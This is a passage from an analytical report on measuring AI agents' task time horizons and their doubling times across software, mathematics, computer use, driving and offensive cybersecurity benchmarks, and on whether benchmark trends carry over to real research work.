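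Models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did much better than smaller ones on short tasks but only slightly better on long ones, so the slope of their curve was steeper, at 0.32 against 0.23. Leading models from 2025 beat those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount at every task length, with almost identical slopes. The similar slopes support using a constant β to calculate doubling times over the period of the study.

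### When length no longer predicts success

As β approaches zero, the doubling time also approaches zero, even if AI is barely improving. At zero, the success rate is the same for tasks of every length, so there is no horizon to double. METR found a case close to this in benchmarks that ask questions about videos, where it used video length as task length. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated that the model's success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

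If video length is treated as task length, a model released in early 2024 would have a horizon of more than 16 hours, though it could do only a few minutes' worth of software work. But a question about a film, such as what colour the hero's car is, can be answered without watching the whole film. METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow with the length of the video. People can also skip through a video, so its length is a poor guide even to how long a person would take.

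METR checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relationship between video length and success rate. It ran GPT-4o mini on CG-Bench, a set of 3,000 questions with notes on which parts of each video contain the answer. Doubling the length of the relevant parts lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. METR had no data on how long people take to answer these questions, and it acknowledges that those times might predict difficulty better.

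METR therefore leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models have a β below 0.25. At that slope, doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. The job tasks, with a slope of 0.09, would be left out. Their slope is measured precisely, unlike the one for videos, so length does affect success a little. But the effect is too small for the horizon to be a useful measure of what AI can do, or for its doubling time to be a useful measure of how fast AI is improving. The success rate on tasks of a fixed length is a better measure of both.

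Price can fail as a measure in the same way as length. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relation between a job's price and OpenAI's o1's success on it. A "price horizon" for that model would therefore be meaningless, even though the jobs and prices are real.

### Failure rates as an explanation of the slope

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple reason why longer tasks are harder. In Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the AI system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human working time. To succeed at a task, it has to get through every minute without one. The probability of success is then

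p = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, and h is the system's half-life. A system with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which explains why it can't do a two-day task simply by doing a one-day task twice.

The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate, and every horizon doubles if the failure rate per minute halves. The 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, fairly close to the predicted 32%.

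The slope is harder to match. In Ord's formula, a task twice as long as the horizon has a 25% chance of success, so its log-odds are 1.1 lower than at the horizon. On METR's curve, the log-odds fall by only 0.6, which gives a 35% chance. AI systems therefore do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, and worse on short ones.

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had added a second parameter, k:

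p = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

If k is 1, this is the original formula. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a k below 1, and most were close to 0.6. Models have improved by failing less often at every stage of the task, with little change in k.

Near the horizon, this formula has a slope of about 0.96·k per doubling of task length, so a k of 0.6 gives a slope of 0.58, almost the same as METR's average. The formula also shows why a flatter slope shortens doubling times. To double the horizon, an AI system has to reduce the exponent (t/h)^k, which measures its total exposure to failure, by a factor of 2^k. That is a cut of 50% if k is 1, 34% if k is 0.6, and only 7% if k is about 0.1, which corresponds to the slope for the job tasks.

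One explanation for a low k, given by Mertens and colleagues, is that longer tasks don't have proportionally more interdependent steps. If each such step carries the same risk and the number of steps grows as t^k, a software task that takes ten times as long has about four times as many, while a job task has 1.3 times as many. An error early in a program can ruin everything built on it, but a weak paragraph in a long report usually spoils only that paragraph.

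The data don't prove this explanation. Ord noted in the original paper that a mixture of tasks can produce the same pattern as a falling failure rate. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task but higher in some tasks than in others. The long tasks on which a system succeeds will mostly be those with low failure rates, so the combined curve flattens even though the system never becomes more reliable as it works. Ord also reports that the version with k and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but the version with k gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long.

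People's success falls off even more slowly, with a k of about 0.37. This matters a lot if the standard is human reliability instead of a fixed 50%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI system is more reliable than the people in METR's data. By that definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

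The models and their results are the same in both cases. If β is the slope for AI and βₕ is the slope for people, the lengths at which the two curves cross have a doubling time of

T = (β − βₕ) / g.

With slopes in the ratio 0.6 to 0.37, this is 38% of the doubling time at 50%, or about 2.6 months instead of 6.8. That closes most of the gap between 6.8 months and the post's figure. But the human curve is a weak standard because, according to METR, many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models.

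### Why some technologies improve faster

The other part of the doubling time is g, the yearly gain in ability, which also varies between task families. One likely cause is that developers can train models more easily on tasks that a program can score. Research on older technologies suggests that the way a technology is built can also limit how fast it improves.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled a technology as a set of connected parts. Changing one part affects the costs of d parts, including itself. Engineers try changes at random and keep only those that lower the total cost of the affected parts. With d = 1, if a part's new cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the chance of beating the current cost c is c, and the average saving is half of c. Each attempt therefore lowers the cost by c²/2 on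 average. If a change affects d parts, all of them have to turn out well together, and the chance of that is proportional to c^d. With m as the number of attempts and K as a constant,

dc/dm = −K·c^(d+1), so that c eventually falls as m^(−1/d).

This is a power law, like the one in Eth's argument, with an exponent of 1/d. If the number of attempts doubles every year, cost halves every year when d is 1 but only every three years when d is 3. When d is 3, each doubling of attempts cuts cost by about 20%, which is typical for factories. The full model has another parameter for how hard it is to improve a single part.

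When some parts have more connections than others, the part hardest to improve eventually limits how fast the whole technology improves. If there is only one such bottleneck, costs stay flat for long periods and then drop suddenly when someone improves it. If there are many equally connected parts, progress is smooth. The same process of trial and error can therefore produce a smooth exponential for one technology and a jerky path for another.

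Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, used this result to explain why some technologies improve by 3% a year and others by 65%, which correspond to doubling times of about 23 years and 13 months. In their model, all technologies draw on one pool of ideas, which grows exponentially at a rate K. The improvement rate of a particular technology is

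K · A / d,

where A measures how strongly performance responds to a change in the design. Computer chips do well on both counts. Making a chip's features 10% smaller raises the computation per unit of volume by more than a third, while making a combustion engine 10% larger raises its power per unit of volume by 10% at most. Chip designers can also keep components from disturbing one another, because the parts exchange only tiny amounts of power. In an engine, heat and vibration from one part affect the rest. If A differs by a factor of three or four between technologies and d by a factor of six, improvement rates can differ by a factor of 18 to 24. The observed range is about 22.

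Basnet and Magee tested the part about connections in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016). They took the 100 most-cited patents for each of 27 technologies and counted uses of six words that tend to appear when one part causes trouble for another, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count (p = 0.002). In 20 repeats of the test, each on a random selection of 14 technologies, the correlation was always between 0.41 and 0.81.

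A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31% of the variation in improvement rates. Word counts are a crude measure of how a machine works, and the researchers had to leave out genome sequencing because its patents are full of chemical formulas. The result supports the theory, but other differences between technologies matter too.

The theory applies only partly to AI. The same language model may write programs, answer legal questions and plan lessons, so these task families don't each have a separate design. The theory applies better to a system such as a self-driving car, where a change to the cameras can affect the software that recognises pedestrians, which in turn affects the braking. Dependence between the parts of a system lowers g, while dependence between the steps of a task raises β. Either one lengthens the doubling time, but only a lower g means that AI is improving more slowly.

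## Measured doubling times in different kinds of task

In July 2025, METR put nine existing benchmarks on the time-horizon scale to see whether the pace on its software tasks was unusual, and found that it was not. Horizons on mathematics, science questions and programming doubled every two to six months. Horizons on computer use were far shorter but grew about as fast. Only driving was much slower, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any task family.

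### Horizons from published scores

METR ran almost no new tests for this comparison. It took scores that other groups had published and fitted the same kind of logistic curve as in its software work. If a benchmark had scores for individual tasks, or for its easy, medium and hard tasks separately, the fit gave both the horizon and the slope. With only an overall score and the assumed slope of 0.6, METR searched for the horizon at which the curve's average prediction matched the score. When every task takes people the same time t and a model solves a share s of them, this amounts to

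h = t · 2^(ln(s/(1 − s)) / 0.6).

Many of METR's figures are extrapolations beyond the length of the tasks tested. For example, a model that solves 80% of a set of ten-minute tasks would have a horizon of about 50 minutes. On METR's own software tasks, the shortcut used for these estimates gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the full method, and usually within 25%.

The human times vary much more in quality. METR averaged the times that two experts had recorded for each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, it used the length of recorded demonstrations. Thomas Kwa worked through 28 of the contest problems in MATH without a calculator and got 24 right. He assumed 8, 20 and 40 minutes for the easy, medium and hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench, based on his memory of practising similar ones for job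 interviews.

Nobody measured how long each question takes on the AIME, an American school contest with 15 questions and a three-hour limit. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives a range from about 5 minutes to 24. To allow for wrong answers, it then divided each time by the chance of answering correctly. The result is the total time people would spend if they tried the question one after another until somebody succeeded. For a contestant who gets about ten questions right, METR put the chance of success at 98% on the first question and 10% on the last, so the first stays at about 5 minutes and the last rises to about four hours.

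This adjustment shortens the measured doubling time. It widens the range of task lengths from 2.3 doublings to 5.6, so a model that improves from the easiest question to the hardest passes through more than twice as many doublings. METR's doubling time for a mock AIME was about three months, but without the adjustment it would have been about seven months. METR didn't adjust its software tasks this way, so part of the apparent lead of mathematics over software comes from the method.

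The table shows the results. METR estimated that time horizons for computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. If software and reasoning horizons are about 100 minutes, computer-use horizons are about one to three minutes.

| Task family | 50% horizon | Doubling time | Date | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research (METR's tasks) | about 100 minutes | about 4 months | early 2025 | Good: METR timed people on most tasks and tested the models itself |
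| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months | mid-2025 | Fair: real expert times, but the best models were near the ceiling |
| Contest mathematics (MATH, mock AIME) | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months | mid-2025 | Mixed: detailed AI scores for the mock AIME, but rough human times |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months | mid-2025 | Mixed: scores by difficulty, but one person's rule of thumb for human times |
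| Computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | 1 to 3 minutes | similar to the rows above | March 2025 | Fair: recorded human times, but an assumed slope for OSWorld |
| Driving (Tesla) | not much shorter than software | about 20 months | mid-2025 | Weak: drivers' reports on one company's cars |

Gaps in the published scores can also distort the trends. The earliest model on the LiveCodeBench leaderboard was Claude 3 Haiku, and METR thinks the larger Claude 3 Opus would have scored much higher. A starting point that is too low makes later growth look faster than it was. METR found the same problem in two sets of AIME scores, where the set with fewer models from early 2024 had the steeper trend.

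### Level and rate

Computer use and driving trailed software in different ways. Computer use had a lower level, meaning a shorter horizon at the same date. Driving had a lower rate, meaning that its horizon took longer to double. If two task families share a doubling time T and one horizon is R times as long as the other, the ratio stays the same and the weaker family follows at a constant distance in time:

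lag = T · log₂ R.

With a doubling time of four months, a fiftyfold gap is a lag of about 23 months. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind. If two kinds of task have different doubling times, the lag between them is not constant, because the gap keeps widening.

Time horizons can differ greatly between tasks that seem similar. METR points out that programs overtook the best human players at chess in 1997 but at Go only in 2016, and that chess programs could plausibly have horizons of years. According to the essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, AI systems could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read, yet the best of them scored only a little over 40% on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, half of which take a person less than two minutes. METR expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

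### Driving

METR based the driving figure on the average distance that Tesla's Full Self-Driving software covers between disengagements, when the driver has to take over. The website Tesla FSD Tracker collects these distances from surveys and two tracking apps. The other benchmarks instead have a fixed list of tasks, and a model passes or fails each one.

METR assumed speeds of 30 miles per hour in the city and 60 on the highway and gave city and highway miles equal weight, so an average mile takes 1.5 minutes. If the software is equally likely to fail in every minute, as in Ord's half-life formula, its 50% horizon is the average time between failures multiplied by ln 2, or about 0.69. A car that averages 100 miles between disengagements averages 150 minutes between them, so its 50% horizon is 104 minutes.

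The driving horizon is a failure rate expressed as a length of time. A long drive isn't a long task in METR's usual sense, because several drivers can share it, and whoever drives the fifth hour needs to know little about what happened in the first.

The horizon in driving grew slowly partly because success falls faster with task length than it does in software. With a constant failure rate, each doubling of length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.96 near the horizon, compared with 0.6 on METR's software tasks. Doubling the horizon in driving therefore takes 1.6 times as much improvement in log-odds. But the doubling time in driving was five times as long as in software, so the log-odds must also have improved at about a third of the rate, roughly 0.6 a year compared with 1.8.

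Driving also requires much more than 50% reliability, because a sleeping passenger can't check the car's driving the way a software company can check the work of a model that fails half the time. Suppose a car has a 50% horizon of two hours, and its owner wants to sleep through one-hour trips with a disengagement on only one trip in a thousand. The horizon would have to reach about 690 hours, which is 8.4 doublings away. That would take 14 years at 20 months per doubling, or less than three years at four months per doubling.

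METR notes that Tesla owners might use the driving software only in conditions they know it can handle. If they use it in harder conditions as it improves, the distance between disengagements will grow more slowly than the software's real ability. METR considers it a bigger problem that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the necessary data. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR could not tell how to interpret the claim. The 20-month doubling time for driving therefore describes one company's product up to mid-2025, and the best driving systems may have improved at a different rate. For software tasks, METR follows the best model at each date, whichever company made it.

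### Offensive cybersecurity

Several groups have since applied the same method to offensive cybersecurity, which means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an early attempt from June 2025 that combined five benchmarks. In that attempt, the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, with a doubling time of about five months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a later study by the firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts. The study estimated horizons of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026.

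The two studies found similar doubling times but very different horizons. If horizons double every 5.7 months, as Lyptus found for the period since 2024, a three-hour horizon in February 2026 implies one of about 70 minutes in June 2025. That is more than ten times the six minutes in Peters's study, which gave models a single attempt at each task and had weaker data on how long the tasks take humans. The gap is about 3.5 doublings, so even with identical doubling times, forecasts of when AI will manage a week-long cyberattack would differ by about 20 months.

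*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a stricter standard of 80% success. The institute's researchers timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. They limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Under this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

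| Study | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 50% | up to June 2025 | about 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | 50% | since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | 50% | since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, November 2025 estimate | 50% and 80% | up to November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 estimate | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.7 months |

AISI checked its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The real uncertainty is wider than that range, since three months earlier AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. For the same period and success rate, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software data. This close agreement is partly expected, because METR's software tasks include some on cybersecurity.

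The next two models AISI tested, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend, but the tasks were too easy to show by how much. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

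AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and a newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts. This doesn't mean that the model has a 20-hour horizon, because the range is a single task and AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on it, 40 times the limit in its horizon tests.

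Progress since then has been very fast. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks for these tests. These results show that capability is still rising, but estimating a doubling time would require many tasks of known length.

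### Mathematics and science after 2025

The tests that METR used for mathematics and science can no longer measure how fast AI is improving. GPQA Diamond was already becoming a poor measure in mid-2025, because the best models did almost as well on questions that took experts a long time as on quick ones. METR suggested adding FrontierMath, because its much harder problems gave it a much higher ceiling. About 14 months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. By then the model had also helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics.

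A horizon of 100 minutes that doubled every three months would grow to about 42 hours in 14 months. The scores are compatible with that, but also with much faster growth, because even the hardest AIME question counts as only four hours of work after METR's adjustment.

### Did computer use keep pace?

Computer use offers a better check on METR's comparison, because a much longer test has appeared since. The computer-use horizon was about two minutes in March 2025, and would have reached 27 minutes by June 2026 if it doubled every four months. At equal growth rates, the ratio between the two horizons stays the same, so the software horizon should still have been about 50 times longer.

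The original OSWorld became too easy to test this. It has 361 simple tasks on a Linux computer, such as changing a setting or editing a document, and people succeed at about 72% of them. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best specialised agent at 90.2% in August. Some of the rise from 40% may come from repairs to the benchmark, as its developers at XLANG Lab dealt with more than 300 problems, including unclear instructions and websites that had changed.

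XLANG Lab and its collaborators then made a harder version. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the old benchmark. In one, an AI system has to claim travel expenses by reading the company's rules, matching receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, and revising the claim when a new message arrives halfway through. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the corrected version of the old benchmark but completed only 20.6% of the new tasks.

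Those two scores are enough to estimate the slope and the horizon for Opus 4.8. METR mentions this method but considers it rough because the benchmarks contain different kinds of task. A typical old task takes 2.6 minutes after METR's adjustment for human failures, and a typical new one takes 96 minutes, which is 5.2 doublings longer. The log-odds of success fall from 1.62 on the old tasks to −1.35 on the new ones, so the slope is 2.97/5.2, or 0.57, close to the 0.6 that METR assumed. The horizon is about 19 minutes.

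By this estimate, the computer-use horizon grew from 2 minutes to 19 in about 15 months, doubling every 4.7 months, slightly slower than the forecast. The best models had software horizons of about 19 minutes in late 2024, so computer use was still a little under two years behind. The gap in horizon length hadn't closed either, since Opus 4.6 already had a software horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, nearly 40 times as long.

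The 19-minute estimate may be too high. On the new tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded only 20–24% of the time, whereas a 19-minute horizon would give about 40% on a half-hour task. Opus 4.8 is somewhat better, but not by enough to explain the difference. The new benchmark deliberately includes tasks with hidden information and conflicting records, so its tasks are probably harder than old ones of the same length. If the success rate at half an hour is 22%, the horizon is about six minutes and the doubling time is about nine months. The horizon for computer use has therefore kept growing quickly, but these data don't show whether it grew as fast as the horizon for software or much more slowly.

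Mistakes in scoring are a smaller problem. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In 10.7% of them the AI system had succeeded, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. If the same share of Opus 4.8's failures were really successes, its score on the new benchmark would rise from 20.6% to about 29%. Its estimated horizon would increase by roughly half, which is less than one doubling.

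The choice between full and partial credit makes more difference. A model completes an OSWorld 2.0 task only if it passes every check, and a task has 27 checks on average. The model's partial score is the average share of checks it passes. Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8%, which would imply a horizon of two hours if it were mistaken for a success rate. The 72.6% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra is also a partial score.

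The rate of full completion has risen since June. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists 31.4% for Claude Opus 5, in a run by Snorkel AI, and 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. With a slope of 0.57, 32% corresponds to a horizon of about 38 minutes, double that of Opus 4.8 in less than half a year. Anthropic reports 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but with changes to the tasks and the scoring. The apparent doubling is only approximate, because the other runs also differ in the software around the model and Meta tested a later version of the benchmark.

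The reasons for failure have changed over time. In the original OSWorld study, more than 75% of the failed attempts that the researchers examined involved clicking in the wrong place. On the new tasks, the models rarely have trouble with the mouse, so better clicking alone could not have kept the horizon growing. Instead, they forget instructions, miss messages that arrive while they work, guess when they should ask the user, and finish without checking the result.

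The time horizon for computer use has been moving through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of software tasks rises little with task length. If the same is true of computer use, doublings beyond half an hour may require more improvement than the recent ones did, and the doubling time could lengthen.

### Which tasks have benchmarks

The comparison covers few of the tasks that people do for a living. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that these benchmarks leave out most of their key skills. Robotics is represented only by RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. METR used 18 of them and assumed a person would take as long as the recorded demonstrations. Laboratory biology is missing, although GPQA includes biology questions and METR listed ProtocolQA, a test on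 laboratory procedures, as a possible addition. The study by Mertens and colleagues covers many more occupations, but its doubling time of 2.7 months comes mostly from a nearly flat slope.

The tasks that have benchmarks are probably among those with shorter doubling times. METR expects them to be easier than real work in the same field, because they are nearly always easy to run and score, and therefore easy to train on. METR also suspects that researchers tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. A test on which every model scores zero for five years attracts little attention and provides no data for calculating a doubling time.

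METR's method strengthens this bias because it calculates a doubling time from the period in which the horizon rises from the length of the shortest tasks in a benchmark to the length of the longest. If AI failed at every task in some family from 2019 to 2023 and then mastered nearly all of them in 2024, the doubling time would describe only 2024.

Driving has the longest doubling time of the kinds of task compared, and it is the only one whose data come from ordinary use instead of a benchmark. Either driving is unusually hard or benchmarks make progress look faster than it is in practice, but one example isn't enough to tell which.

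## Whether trends on benchmarks carry over to real work

METR's tasks are tidier than much of the work people do, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. METR itself noted, when it published the first chart in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, that AI systems couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's job. Nearly everyone accepts that AI does worse on real work than on benchmarks, but people disagree about whether it also improves more slowly on real work.

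### A constant gap or a widening one

A checkable task is one whose result a program can score quickly. Most paid work is messier. Under the constant-gap hypothesis, which Noosphere89 favours, the horizon on messy work follows the same exponential as the horizon on checkable tasks, but some time later. Under the rate-gap hypothesis, the horizon on messy work has a longer doubling time, so it falls further behind.

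If h_c and h_m are the time horizons on checkable and messy work, and T_c and T_m are their doubling times, then

log₂(h_c / h_m) = G + (1/T_c − 1/T_m) · t,

where G is the gap at the start, counted in doublings. With equal doubling times, the last term is zero and the gap stays at G. Suppose that the checkable horizon is 32 times as long as the messy one and doubles every 3.6 months. With a constant gap, messy work is always 18 months behind. If the messy horizon takes 7.2 months to double, the gap itself doubles every 7.2 months, and after two years it is more than 300-fold.

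A single comparison, however careful, can only measure G. To tell the hypotheses apart, a researcher must measure both horizons on at least two dates, using the same standard of success and messy tasks of constant difficulty.

### Why checkable tasks may improve faster

The main reason to expect faster progress on some tasks than on others is how developers now train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its successful attempts, so every attempt needs a score. Scoring an attempt at a mathematics problem, or at a program that has to pass tests, takes seconds and costs almost nothing. If an expert paid $100 an hour has to spend 15 minutes judging each attempt, scoring 10,000 attempts costs $250,000. When the task is choosing a research direction, it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

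The score also has to be reliable. If an expert's verdict is wrong one time in four, this halves the average difference in score between good and bad attempts, and the model needs about four times as many attempts to learn the same thing. According to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

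Training on checkable tasks can still help with messy ones, because both require skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. Suppose success falls equally steeply with task length on both kinds of work. If every gain in the log-odds of success on checkable tasks brought an equal gain on messy ones, the ratio between the two time horizons would stay constant. If only half of each gain carried over, the time horizon on messy tasks would still grow exponentially but take twice as long to double.

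There is some evidence that benchmark trends may not carry over to real work. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. AI performance, measured in log-odds, also improved much more slowly on the text-based job tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied than on METR's software tasks, though subjective ratings may explain part of the difference.

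It is hard to stop benchmarks from overestimating real-world performance by making their tasks more realistic. In a note for METR, Kwa observes that developers can train on anything a program can grade. To avoid any overestimate, a benchmark graded by a program would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard.

### Messiness and holistic scoring

In METR's first time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues tested whether AI systems improve at a different rate on messier tasks. For each of the longer tasks, they counted how many of 16 awkward features of real work it had, such as mistakes that can't be undone, an environment that changes during the work, and no clear description of success. AI systems did worse on tasks with more of these features than the tasks' length alone predicted. But success rates rose about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as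 on the cleaner half, which is consistent with a constant gap in performance between the two.

The test covered only a narrow range of messy tasks. The average task had about three of the 16 messiness features and none had more than eight, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. A program or a fixed procedure could also score every task, so developers could have trained models even on tasks like those in the "messy" half.

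In August 2025, METR scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two ways on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks took the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. METR first ran the developers' automatic tests, then had people review the code as a whole and judge whether the project could accept it unchanged. The model passed the tests 38% of the time, not far from the 44% that METR's success curve predicts for a task of that length. But none of the code that METR reviewed was ready to use. It typically lacked adequate tests or documentation, or broke the project's formatting rules.

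A success rate of zero makes the gap look larger than it was in practice. Fixing the code that passed would have taken 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time needed to do the whole task by hand, so the model saved time even on work that failed the stricter standard. Some of the defects, such as poor formatting and test coverage, are easy to check automatically, and developers could add these checks to the scores they train on. The study tested one model on one date, so it measured the size of the gap but not how fast it was changing.

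### Tasks that need judgement

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that are harder to check, depend on judgement and matter for automating AI research. In one, models had to design a new evaluation of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

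The design of an evaluation, for example, is hard to check. A design with clear instructions and working code can look convincing but measure the wrong thing. An experienced researcher may notice this only after some thought, and two researchers who disagree may have no quick way to settle it.

Models are improving at evaluation design, however. A year earlier, every model was "clearly below the bar", and Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". This meets the condition in Noosphere89's argument, that capability is increasing at all, but it isn't enough to calculate a doubling time. The ratings rank the designs without measuring the distance between them, so they don't show whether the improvement was large or small compared with a year's progress in software.

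Faisal adds that there are few judgement tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work. Researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate the organisation (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The same newsletter reports that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Progress on the game is easy to track from month to month because each run is clearly won or lost. The 11 office tasks have results from only one date so far, which is not enough to show a trend.

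### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

The most detailed data on real work come from OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how often coding agents finish tasks that the company's researchers give them. An agent is an AI system that can run commands and act on the results. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

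| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.28 |

The last column is calculated from the others. The gains are 1.8 to 2.2 log-odds a year, compared with about 2.0 a year on METR's software tasks at the current doubling time. By these figures, agents have been improving about as fast on OpenAI's real research tasks as on METR's benchmark.

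Agents' time horizons are much shorter on real work than on METR's benchmark. If the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length, and each band stands for its middle value, the agents' 50% horizon on real work was about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. By METR's original estimates, the best models had reached those horizons on its own tasks in February and August 2025. Performance on real work therefore lagged the benchmark by 13 months in March and 14 months in October, a nearly constant gap. METR later raised its estimate for GPT-5, which increases the second lag to about 16 months.

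OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so this comparison doesn't isolate changes in capability. Such a change could bias the success rate in either direction. If researchers learn what agents are good at and stop giving them hopeless tasks, the rate rises even without a better model. It falls if they come to trust agents and give them harder tasks of the same length. OpenAI's earlier report, from September, found that delegation of higher-level and longer tasks was becoming more common, which is some reason to suspect a downward bias but doesn't rule out an upward one.

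Success also varies greatly between types of task. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users). The gap is 2.4 log-odds, or more than a year of progress at the rate in the table. Differences in how easily results can be checked can't fully explain it, because tests can show whether inference code runs correctly and how fast it is, whereas deciding that a training run looks unhealthy takes some judgement. The tasks may also have differed in length.

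These data are also an imperfect sample of messy work. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded and how long a person would have needed, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The remaining tasks are therefore real work, but work that a classifier could judge. Choosing what to research is mostly missing from the data. Agents did very little high-level planning, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that staff whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement. The staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

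Unaided success is a demanding standard, since an employee who asks one question halfway through a task hasn't failed at it. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report involved at least one human intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, which helps to explain how OpenAI could make this claim while its agents still failed at most half-day tasks when left alone. Help from agents was also valuable to the people using them. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months.

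### Naam's critique

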